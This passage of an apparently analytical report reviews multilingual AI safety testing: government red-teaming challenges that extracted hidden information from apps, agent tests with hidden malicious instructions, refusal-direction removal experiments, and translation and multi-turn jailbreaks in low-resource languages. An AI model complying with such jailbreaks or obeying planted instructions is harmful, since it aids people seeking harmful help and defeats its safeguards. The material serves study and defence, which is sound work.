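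Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but exposed the agent to hidden malicious instructions, or were easy to carry out unsafely. An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks and completed the harmless ones safely. Depending on the language, the better agent passed 33 to 57 percent of the time, with a mean of 46 percent, and the other passed 14 to 35 percent, with a mean of 23 percent.

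Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the better agent, and they showed no consistent pattern across languages. A two-point difference is about three tasks.

The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks, and these failures lowered the pass rate. Translation made this worse, because if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the software tool, the tool could fail and the agent could lose a point for the translation error.

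One judge model disagreed with the annotators in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and another disagreed in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. One of the judges officially supports only English.

The rates were much higher than in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues point to the difficulty of judging agents, but the rates may also have risen because Singapore this time kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so annotators were less likely to be swayed by them.

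Singapore and Korea followed this with a test of their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks. None was both correct and safe on all of them. The two institutes built their test environments independently to see whether doing so would affect the findings, so the study is mainly a check on methods.

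### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red teaming challenge, in which people try to make a system fail, with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. It brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and more than 300 people from seven countries took part online. The experts tested four models in English and in Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai or Vietnamese.

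The challenge tested for cultural bias. Experts from each country first named the stereotypes that concerned them most. India added caste and South Korea added physical appearance to the challenge's standard categories. Participants then wrote prompts as ordinary users would, without trying to attack the model, and succeeded when the model gave a biased answer.

In half a day, participants collected 1,335 successes, 86.1 percent of which took only one prompt. Prompts in the regional languages produced 69.4 percent of the successes and English prompts 30.6 percent. These shares are not failure rates. If participants also wrote 69.4 percent of their prompts in regional languages, the models would have shown bias at the same rate in English and the regional languages. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills influenced the result.

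IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) does give success rates for the second challenge, held in January 2026. After training in a practice session, more than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated apps. They tested each app in English and in a regional language. Each app ran on either Google's Gemma 3 27B or a Southeast Asian adaptation of it. The report sorts the attempts into four broad types.

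| Type of attempt | Success in English | Average success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on gaps in language understanding | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Relying on how the model breaks up text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Relying on authority or social custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Reframing the app's instructions | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The regional-language apps did much worse on one type, somewhat worse on another, about the same on the third and better on the fourth. Separate results for each type are a better guide to what needs fixing than a single multilingual score.

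An earlier summary, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), reports a larger difference between languages. One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the information out of an app in English, but succeeded at once in Khmer. However, the puzzles were the same in both languages, so anyone who solved the English version first would have had a head start on the Khmer one.

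Vietnamese participants quickly found a weakness by prompting in their own language. They then tried Vietnamese prompts on apps set up for other languages, such as Malay, but the prompts did not work as well there.

After the first challenge, IMDA reported that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was looking to run a similar exercise in languages beyond Hindi. In Africa, Adan and colleagues reviewed 12 evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. None documented a standing operation with its own computing power, a permanent team and funding for several years. Kenya's AI Safety Institute came closest, lacking only the computing power.

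### What government tests can add to a safety case

A developer that tests its own model chooses the prompts, the graders and what to publish. In these exercises, governments made most of those choices. They also supplied native speakers who knew local law and custom, and they published disagreements that a company might have left out. The number of disagreements in Japanese, for example, is good evidence that a safety case should not rely on a judge model alone to grade Japanese responses.

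The prompts from the ten-language exercise are also public, so a developer can run them on a new model and have native speakers grade the answers. A good score would call for some caution, because the model may have seen the prompts in training. The network's guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns about this problem and recommends checking automatic grading against human judgement. But the guide mainly covers capability tests and leaves out refusal tests, red teaming and agents, which make up most of the network's multilingual work. After a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network planned further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

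An institute can take part in a joint exercise without being able to repeat it. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running the models in any of the three joint exercises, although Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third. The records do not show whether the two countries chose not to run them. A safety case needs new evidence whenever the model changes, so an institute that can grade Swahili answers but relies on another country to run the model cannot check an update by itself.

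The institutes also hid which model got which score in the language comparisons of the second and third exercises. Developers therefore cannot cite the results to support a particular model, and hospitals cannot use them to choose between models.

The published language comparisons name no current frontier model, and none tested speech. Only one of the seven apps in Singapore's 2026 challenge accepted images, which is too few to assess image input in the languages of 14 countries. The network tested cybersecurity separately from its language comparisons, and none of the multilingual tests measured whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. These exercises provide a method that could be extended to those capabilities, or to spoken requests in Swahili, but they provide no results on them.

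## Inferring safety in languages that were not tested

A developer who tests a model in thirty languages and releases it to speakers of several hundred has to infer how it behaves in the untested languages. Some researchers hold that refusal works through an internal mechanism that all languages share, so safety learned in English carries over. Others find that harmful requests in low-resource languages barely activate that mechanism. Experiments support both views, and the results are more compatible than they first appear.

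### The case for a shared mechanism

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model updates in turn. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in these numbers controls refusal in English. To find this *refusal direction*, researchers average a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

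*r* = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless).

Removing this direction from chat models' activations largely eliminated their ability to refuse, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind XSafety) tested whether the English direction also controls refusal in other languages. The researchers machine-translated the prompts into 13 languages and gave several open models 572 harmful prompts in each language, before and after removing the English direction. Removing it made the models far more compliant in every language where they normally refused. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90 percent or more.

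*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) suggests why this might happen. The researchers decoded the activations of four models mid-sentence and found that these often corresponded to an English word before the model produced its equivalent in another language. In Mandarin text, this happened for 41 percent of words in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71 percent in Gemma 2 27B. But besides English, they studied only French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, so their results are weak evidence about languages that are rare in training data.

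The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that three of the models in the refusal study complied with before any intervention.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

A shared refusal mechanism did not protect Yoruba speakers. Removing the refusal direction shows that refusals depend on a shared mechanism where they occur, but not that harmful prompts in every language activate it.

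Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They found that the models' activations separated harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly in other languages than in English. However, their measure of separation predicts behaviour poorly. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba, but it refused nearly everything in German and very little in Yoruba.

### The case for a weak connection

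Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence in *The Language Barrier* that safety training transfers poorly. Before any safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource languages (77.4 percent) and low-resource ones (80.4 percent). They then trained it on examples of safe answers, translated into five languages of each kind. The rates fell to 57.4 and 70.6 percent, so the gap grew from 3 points to 13 even though the training data were balanced.

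A second method did worse. It used a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model can learn to produce better ones. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 49 percent of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

Shen and colleagues blame the shortage of text in low-resource languages during pre-training, when a model learns language from large amounts of text. Their direct test of this explanation is weak. A version of the model with extra multilingual pre-training improved by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap between them did not change. Llama 2 is also an old model, and *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that safety training on its newer multilingual data improved resistance to attacks in languages other than English.

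Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the refusal direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also wrote localised versions. For each language, the researchers computed the difference between harmful and harmless activations, *r*_L, and measured how much of the English direction, *r*_en, it contained:

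retained share = (*r*_en · *r*_L) / (*r*_en · *r*_en).

A share of 100 percent would mean that the full English signal was present, and zero would mean that none of it was. Across three models and four languages, the share was below 10 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations, and negative in some of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, at 27 percent, and native speakers also found Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili. Localising the prompts made little difference to the share.

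These percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the harmless English prompts came from a different source than the harmless prompts in the African languages. For example, the harmless Twi prompts came from a collection of translated sentences, and the English ones came from a set of safety prompts. The difference between "harmful" and "harmless" prompts therefore also includes a difference between kinds of text.

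The study also lacks a comparison with a language such as German, in which the models refuse reliably. Retaining 10 percent of the English signal would be very low if German retained 80 percent, but unremarkable if German retained 15 percent. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable control language exists for models of this size. But Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they used, refused more than 96 percent of harmful prompts in German in the earlier study.

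They conclude that the models understand harmful requests in these languages but fail to connect them to refusal. Their main example is a Swahili answer from Mistral, which they describe in the text as coherent and compliant, but the note under the same answer says that the model had only a limited understanding of the prompt.

### What reconciles the two

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model did not refuse.

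| Condition | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English direction removed | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| The language's own direction removed | 99.8 | 95.5 | 72.2 | 92.0 |
| English direction added | not given | 1 | 41 | 43 |

The model refused only 12 percent of the Bashkir prompts, and about four-fifths of those refusals disappeared when Ivanova removed the refusal direction computed from English prompts. Adding that direction cut compliance by more than half in both Bashkir and Tajik. So the refusal mechanism works in these languages, but harmful prompts seldom activate it. This would also explain why the directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no useful effect, since subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones would leave mostly noise.

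Belarusian is also a low-resource language, but its results were much closer to those for English. Ivanova concludes that transfer is a matter of degree and depends on how well the model already refuses in a language. That fits both sets of earlier results, but a developer can't use it to predict safety in an untested language, because they would have to test the model in that language to learn how well it refuses.

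The study is limited to one model, and Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, without help from native speakers. The compliance percentages count every answer except a refusal, including any that didn't address the request. In Belarusian, compliance was 24.7 percent, but the attack success rate, a stricter measure, was 16 percent. Adding the refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the drop to 41 percent in Bashkir doesn't mean that the model recognised the harm.

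Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at the layer used for the main comparison, but resembled it more at later layers. Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from a single layer, so they may have missed some of the signal. A better test would translate the same harmless prompts into every language, include German as a control, search all the layers, and add and remove the direction to see whether refusals change.

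### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Zhang and colleagues approached the problem statistically, without looking inside the models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. In their version, the students are AI models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language L is

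P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the difference inside the square brackets is zero, the probability is 50 percent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in English |
|---|---|---|
| θ_j | General safety of model *j*; higher is safer | Estimated |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe model *j* is in language L | 0 |
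| β_i | How hard prompt *i* is to handle safely | Estimated |
| γ_L | How much harder language L makes every prompt | 0 |
| τ_iL | Extra difficulty of prompt *i* in language L | 0 |
| α_i | How sharply prompt *i* separates safer models from less safe ones | Estimated, same in all languages |

Suppose a model has θ = 0.92, the average in the study, and an invented prompt has α = 1 and β = −1.5. In English, the difference is 0.92 + 1.5 = 2.42, which gives a 92 percent chance of a safe answer. If the other language has γ = 0.2 and the prompt has τ = 0.58 in that language (the average for the badly translated prompts in the team's audit), the difference falls to 2.42 − 0.2 − 0.58 = 1.64 and the chance falls to 84 percent. If the model is also weaker than usual in that language, with δ = −0.26, the chance is 80 percent.

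The effect depends heavily on α, which averaged 2.72. At that value, the chance of an unsafe answer in the example (with δ = 0) rises from 0.14 percent in English to 1.1 percent in the other language, an increase of only about one percentage point but about eight times the English rate.

More data cannot separate γ from τ in this equation. If every prompt is one unit harder in Bengali, γ could be 1 or every τ could be 1, and the predictions would be identical. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 *anchor prompts* that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages. They dropped prompts that almost always or almost never got safe answers, then used a statistical test to find those that differed least between English and the other languages. They held τ close to zero for these anchors. For the remaining prompts, they assumed that most values of τ are small and a few are large.

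The method depends on choosing sound anchors. The team tested the selection on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Under conditions resembling the real data, between 2.5 and 27 percent of the chosen anchors were faulty. When half of all prompts were harder outside English and none were easier, 60 percent were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. The method is therefore least reliable when translation makes a large share of prompts more dangerous in the same way.

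The team ran the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages (English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese) on 61 model configurations, which produced 1.9 million responses. The configurations were 16 commercial models from five companies, each run at up to four settings for how much its answers vary. Each model behaved very similarly across its settings, so the sample is closer to 16 models than to 61.

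A model that refused one type of harmful request generally refused others, as it would if a single mechanism controlled refusals. The evidence for this was strong on MultiJail but borderline on XSafety. The result supports inferring a model's safety on one type of harm from its safety on another.

Inferring safety for a particular prompt in a particular language is much harder. The language and the category of harm together explained only 8 percent of the variation in τ. An assessor who knows that theft prompts tend to have large gaps, and that Javanese has more such gaps than other languages, still can't tell which Javanese theft prompts will fail.

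### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave their highest rate of unsafe responses in English, which is usually assumed to be the safest language. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations. Counting each model once, at its standard setting, the figure was 6 of 16.

Grok had by far the clearest reversal. Its unsafe-response rate was 22.0 percent in English, 15.4 in Javanese, 14.7 in Swahili and 12.3 in Bengali. In the versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4 percent in English and 18.8 in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3 percent, or nine prompts in 315, so a few prompts could decide which language ranked last.

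A model might appear safer in Javanese because it fails to understand the request. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, and it flagged 2.2 percent of the answers in the three low-resource languages. With those answers excluded, Grok's English rate was still 6 to 10 points higher than the others. The team also read 300 pairs of answers from models that showed the reversal and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource language.

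The audit's instructions were to count every refusal of a harmful request as genuine understanding. A model would therefore pass even if it refused only because it recognised one alarming word or was cautious in unfamiliar languages. To rule out these explanations, the team would have had to ask harmless questions in the same languages and count the refusals.

Other studies have found the same pattern in other models. The reversal appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, including eight from OpenAI that had not shown it on MultiJail. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0 percent of the original English requests and 5.3 percent of translated ones, but the difference was only about one percentage point on a second set of requests. The translated requests had also been rewritten, while the English originals had not, so language may not explain the whole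 difference. Atil and colleagues found that English was the safest language for open models but among the least safe for Claude Sonnet.

Some results also conflict directly. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) used MultiJail with human graders and found that English had the lowest unsafe-response rate for every model tested. DeepSeek's rate was 13.0 percent in Swahili, compared with the 3 percent that Zhang's team found across all ten languages. Different graders, and possibly different model versions, may explain the conflict. A developer can't assume that a new model will follow either pattern.

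Some models do worse in English, and no one has explained why. Because the effect of a language differs between models, no single correction can convert English results into results for another language. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), American participants working in English rated Qwen Omni's answers as less harmful than Pixtral Large's, while Mexican participants working in Spanish rated Qwen Omni's as more harmful. In the item response model, δ represents this kind of difference, and estimating it for a given model and language requires results for that model in that language.

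### Predicting a language left out

Zhang and colleagues tested their model's predictions by hiding all the data from one language, fitting the model to the other nine, and predicting the hidden results. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

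The item response model averaged 0.875 across the hidden languages, ranging from 0.765 to 0.910. Predictions based on each language's average rate scored 0.500 and could not have done better, because with no data on the hidden language they give every answer the same value.

A fairer comparison is each model's average rate in the other languages, which scored 0.701. The item response model also uses the difficulty of each prompt, which probably accounts for most of its advantage. The study did not include a simple baseline combining each model's average with each prompt's average, which might have scored almost as well. Removing the cross-language gap τ from the model left the score at 0.875, as expected, because there are no data to estimate τ for a hidden language.

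AUC also depends only on how prompts are ranked, not on the overall rate of safe answers. In the earlier example with α = 1, suppose the new language had γ = 3 instead of 0.2, and τ = 0. The chance of a safe answer would fall to 36 percent. If all prompts had the same α, neither their ranking nor the AUC would change. A model can therefore predict which prompts are most likely to fail in a new language without predicting how many will.

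Predicting the rate is much harder. In the refusal study, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance averaged 8.5 percent across the 13 languages other than Yoruba, with a high of 29.2 percent in Korean. Its compliance in Yoruba was 82.9 percent, so a tester who used the average of the other 13 languages as a forecast, or even the worst result among them, would have greatly underestimated it.

Even the least-resourced of Zhang's ten languages, such as Swahili and Javanese, have tens of millions of speakers, and the commercial models tested handle them fairly well. The AUC of 0.875 is evidence about leaving out one language from a group like this, so it gives no assurance about Yoruba, Twi or Bashkir.

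For a new developer's model, a simple table may work better than the item response model. When the team held out all of one company's models, the item response model scored 0.834, while a table of how often other companies' models answered the same prompt safely in the same language scored 0.863.

### Limits that need no model

An assessor can state some limits without a theory of how safety transfers. If a model gives no unsafe answers to *n* independent prompts, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is

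1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 75 prompts in one language, the limit is 3.9 percent, close to the 4 percent from the rule of three. The limit assumes that the grader catches every unsafe answer. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 7.8 percent.

Suppose the model then passes 75 prompts in each of ten languages. Having no failures in 750 prompts limits the average failure rate across the ten languages to 0.4 percent. But all the risk could be in one language, where the rate could still be as high as 3.9 percent. For 95 percent confidence that the limits for all ten languages hold at once, each limit has to rise to about 6.8 percent.

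For the eleventh language, these results set no limit at all unless the assessor adds an assumption that connects it to the other ten.

Testing a random selection of languages would support only a weak inference about the rest. Suppose an assessor draws 20 languages at random from a list of 200 and finds none with an unacceptable rate of unsafe responses. If the tests reliably detect such languages, the assessor can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than 26 of the other 180 have an unacceptable rate, but not which ones. Testers almost never choose languages at random. They choose languages for which they can find prompts and native speakers, and models probably handle these better than the rest.

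### Resource level, family and script

Developers can try to infer a model's safety in an untested language from the language's features. Resource level is the most common guide, and it predicts safety well in some studies. A standard scale of language resources runs from 0 to 5, with English at 5. In Ivanova's study, compliance rose as resources fell, from 25 percent in Belarusian (class 3) to 62 percent in Yoruba (class 2) and about 90 percent in Tajik and Bashkir (class 1).

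But the rule fails where a developer might most want to rely on it. Japanese has far more digital text than Thai, yet all three models in the refusal study complied more often in Japanese. All three did worst in Yoruba and second worst in Korean. Vij and colleagues also found weak protection against jailbreaks in Japanese and Korean, as well as in Swahili. Akinode and colleagues found that in African languages, neither the rate of unsafe responses nor that of off-target answers closely followed resource level.

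A model's measured ability in a language may be a better guide to its safety there than the amount of text available in that language. Atil and colleagues found that models tended to give more unsafe responses in languages where their general accuracy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.70. This figure combines several models, so some of the correlation may arise because stronger models are both more accurate and safer. Claude Sonnet's poor results in English also do not fit the pattern.

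Some evidence supports using language family to infer how safe a model is in an untested language. In Migone's study of 78 low-resource languages, risk clustered by family. *Language Unalignability* (2026) reports that family and resource level predict translation quality. But safety can differ greatly within a family. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far less safe in Yoruba than in Swahili, though both are Niger-Congo languages.

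A close relative with plenty of text is a better reason to expect a model to be safe in an untested language, though not a reliable one. Belarusian is close to Russian, and Qwen refused most harmful requests in it. Tajik is so close to Farsi that speakers can largely understand each other, but Qwen refused only 8 percent of harmful requests in Tajik. Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Farsi the Arabic one, which may keep the model from applying what it has learned from Farsi. Ivanova did not test Farsi, so Qwen may also do badly in both.

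The evidence on script is mixed. *Language Unalignability* reports that script did not predict translation quality, but adds that languages with less common scripts also tend to have fewer resources, so the effects are hard to separate. Zhang's team found no meaningful link between τ and how many more tokens a prompt has after translation, but that result concerns differences between prompts. If a script made every prompt in a language harder, the effect would appear in γ or δ instead.

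A tester also cannot measure the effect of script in one language and apply it to another. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that writing South Asian languages in Latin letters changed jailbreak rates by different amounts in each language, with the largest changes in Urdu and Odia. Grading accuracy measured in one language may not hold in another either. Automatic graders agreed with people least often in Amharic, even though it has more resources than several of the African languages that use the Latin alphabet.

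These features are most useful for deciding what to test next. A developer with results in many languages can also check a prediction rule by leaving out each language in turn, predicting its unsafe-response rate from the others, and recording the largest error. If the prediction for a tested language is off by 50 percentage points, the rule can't support a safety claim about similar untested languages.

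Even ten prompts in the language itself would tell a developer more than any of these rules.

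## Judging whether weak command of a language lowers the risk

A model that refuses few harmful requests in Yoruba may also write poor Yoruba. If its answers are too muddled to help anyone, the unsafe-response rate overstates the danger. A developer might then argue in a safety case that the model's poor Yoruba offsets its weak safeguards.

Several findings support this argument. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites research in which models were less safe and worse at following instructions in languages with fewer resources. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a grader that scores both whether the model refused and how useful a harmful answer is. The paper found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, and that earlier automatic graders had overstated how well jailbreaks work. With the same scoring, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that many attacks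 using ciphers or low-resource languages scored much lower than their refusal rates would suggest, probably because the answers were poor.

### When the offset holds

The argument treats risk as a product:

risk = chance of compliance × usefulness of the answer.

Usefulness here is the average helpfulness of the answers in which the model complied, scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as possible). The table applies the formula to two invented models.

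| | Chance of compliance | Usefulness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards, English | 1% | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Strong safeguards, other language | 10% | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Weak safeguards, English | 20% | 0.9 | 0.180 |
| Weak safeguards, other language | 30% | 0.4 | 0.120 |

For the model with strong English safeguards, the risk in the other language is more than four times the risk in English, even though the answers are less than half as useful. For the model with weak safeguards, the drop in usefulness is enough to make the risk lower in the other language. Weak command of a language lowers the risk only if usefulness falls by a larger factor than compliance rises. If compliance rises tenfold, for example, usefulness has to drop from 0.9 to below 0.09.

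Weak command of a language is least likely to offset a higher rate of unsafe answers when the model refuses almost all harmful requests in English. In tests by Akinode and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe-response rate was 29 times as high in Yoruba as in English, so its unsafe answers in Yoruba would have to be no more than a twenty-ninth as useful to cancel out the increase.

A single usefulness figure also hides how much errors matter for different harms. A threatening message full of grammatical mistakes is still a threat, but one wrong step can ruin a set of chemical instructions. The average matters less when someone can ask repeatedly, compare the answers and use the best one.

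### Whether answers get worse where refusals fail

The usefulness of a harmful answer is hard to measure, because the grader has to know whether the instructions would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then bypassed the refusals in eight ways and checked how many of the resulting answers were correct.

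One of the eight methods was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 44.5 percent of the hardest maths problems, and translation cut its accuracy by more than 40 percent, to below 27 percent. However, a 40 percent loss of accuracy would cancel out only a 1.7-fold rise in compliance.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation between how often a method got past refusals and how much it reduced accuracy, but that comparison was between methods rather than languages. Atil and colleagues compared languages and found that models tended to be less safe in those where they were less accurate. This supports the offset argument's first premise, but it doesn't show that the loss of accuracy is large enough to offset the lower safety.

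The loss of capability also seems to be shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that the average loss on biology questions fell from 33.1 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7 percent for the stronger Opus 4.6. The jailbreaks did not include plain translation, but the paper's advice that safety cases should not rely on such a loss also applies to translation.

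### A test in four South African languages

Marx and Dunaiski, in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, examined whether bad translation can make a model look safe. They tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and had people grade the answers. The first test used 47 single requests from MultiJail, translated by Google Translate. Only DeepSeek's unsafe-response rate exceeded 10 percent in any language, reaching 17.4 percent in Zulu. Plain translation no longer reliably bypassed these models' safeguards, although Haiku 4.5's results in Yoruba show that it still works on some models.

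The second test used 55 multi-turn conversations, and the rates were far higher, ranging from 52.7 to 83.6 percent in English, depending on the model, and from 21.8 to 58.2 percent in both Xhosa and Zulu. The conversations came from a collection of successful English jailbreaks, which biases the comparison toward high rates in English. The models also gave garbled or irrelevant answers more often in Xhosa and Zulu.

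Native speakers then corrected the opening messages and carried on the conversations themselves, adapting to what the model wrote.

| Language | Machine-translated script | Native speakers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% (no translation) | 88.1% | +15.3 points |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 points |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 point |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 points |
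| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 points |

The paper's conclusion gives different increases, 28.6 percent for Xhosa and 30.6 percent for Zulu. These match neither the increases of 12.3 and 12.7 percentage points, which are the figures to cite, nor the relative increases of 26.9 and 25.8 percent. They are closest to the gains of the most successful translator in each language, 28.4 and 29.7 points.

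Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation, rather than stronger safeguards, explains the low rates in Xhosa and Zulu. Translation probably contributed, but the experiment can't show how much. The English rate rose by 15.3 points without any translation, so the freedom to adapt must matter too. Individual skill also made a large difference. One Xhosa speaker succeeded 37 percent of the time and another 74 percent, and Swahili had only one translator.

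The two columns also seem to cover different models. The scripted rates match the averages over all seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which resisted best overall. The native speakers used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Grok model, so some of the increase may come from using less resistant models.

Even so, the low scripted rates are not evidence of better safeguards in Xhosa, because part of the apparent safety disappeared when someone who spoke the language well took over the conversation.

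### Answers in a different language from the request

A model's weak Yoruba may not limit the help it can give to someone who writes in Yoruba, though the offset argument depends on that limit. The answer may come in another language, as it often did for Telugu prompts in the ten-language government exercise. Developers can also choose the language of the answers. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* explains how to make Claude always answer in one language, such as French, whatever language the user writes in. And the user can put any answer through translation software.

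If the model answers in a language it knows well, the answer's usefulness depends mainly on whether the model understood the request. If it understands 80 percent of the requests it complies with and answers those in English with a usefulness of 0.9, average usefulness is 0.72 instead of 0.4. With a 10 percent chance of compliance, the risk is 0.072, eight times the English figure in the first example. Limited understanding may not lower the risk much, since Zhang's team found signs of incomprehension in only about 2 percent of Grok's answers in low-resource languages.

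### How well current models handle low-resource languages

The argument that a model's weak command of a language lowers the risk was more plausible in 2023. OpenAI reported results on school science questions translated into African languages in its GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024. GPT-4 answered 89.7 percent correctly in English and 83.5 percent in Swahili, but only 31.7 percent in Yoruba, 28.8 percent in Hausa and 27.4 percent in Amharic. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent.

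Current models do much better. Anthropic publishes each model's scores by language on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, as a percentage of the model's English score.

| Model | Yoruba | Swahili | Bengali | Hindi | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 98.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 93.6 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
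| Opus 5.5 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

In an October 2025 version of the page, Anthropic listed Yoruba scores that were 46.1 to 78.9 percent of the English scores for the models of the time. The two versions use different translations of the test, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is large.

If the usefulness of harmful answers were proportional to these scores, Haiku 5.5's weaker Yoruba would offset a rise in compliance from 1 percent to at most 1.15 percent. For Fable 5.2, the limit would be about 1.02 percent. Usefulness may fall further than the scores do, because a multiple-choice test measures reading and knowledge but not writing. A developer who wants to claim a larger drop would need to measure it on written answers, including answers in English.

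Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports an average of 94.0 percent correct on Global-MMLU across 42 languages, and 93.0 percent on MILU, a test in English and ten Indian languages. It gives no scores for individual languages. The 94 percent average could come from scores of 95 percent in 41 languages and 53 percent in the other.

Large gaps in performance remain outside the best-covered languages. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) reports a clear gap on AfroBench, a set of tests in 64 African languages. The post comes from Lelapa AI, which helped develop the benchmark. For most languages, nobody has measured capability well. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) counts fewer than 30 languages with comprehensive benchmarks that are not machine-translated. In the 14 models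 it covers, translation quality was a good indicator of performance on other tasks, so a developer could use a translation test as a cheap first check on whether a model is weak in a language.

The check has to be repeated for each new model. If compliance stays at 10 percent while usefulness rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the risk more than doubles. A combined score like StrongREJECT's would show the increase but not its cause, so developers should report compliance and usefulness separately.

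### What English-only capability tests can miss

A model may fail to retrieve some information it has learned when asked in English, even if English is its strongest language. The Frontier Model Forum raised this risk for technical knowledge that exists mainly in other languages.

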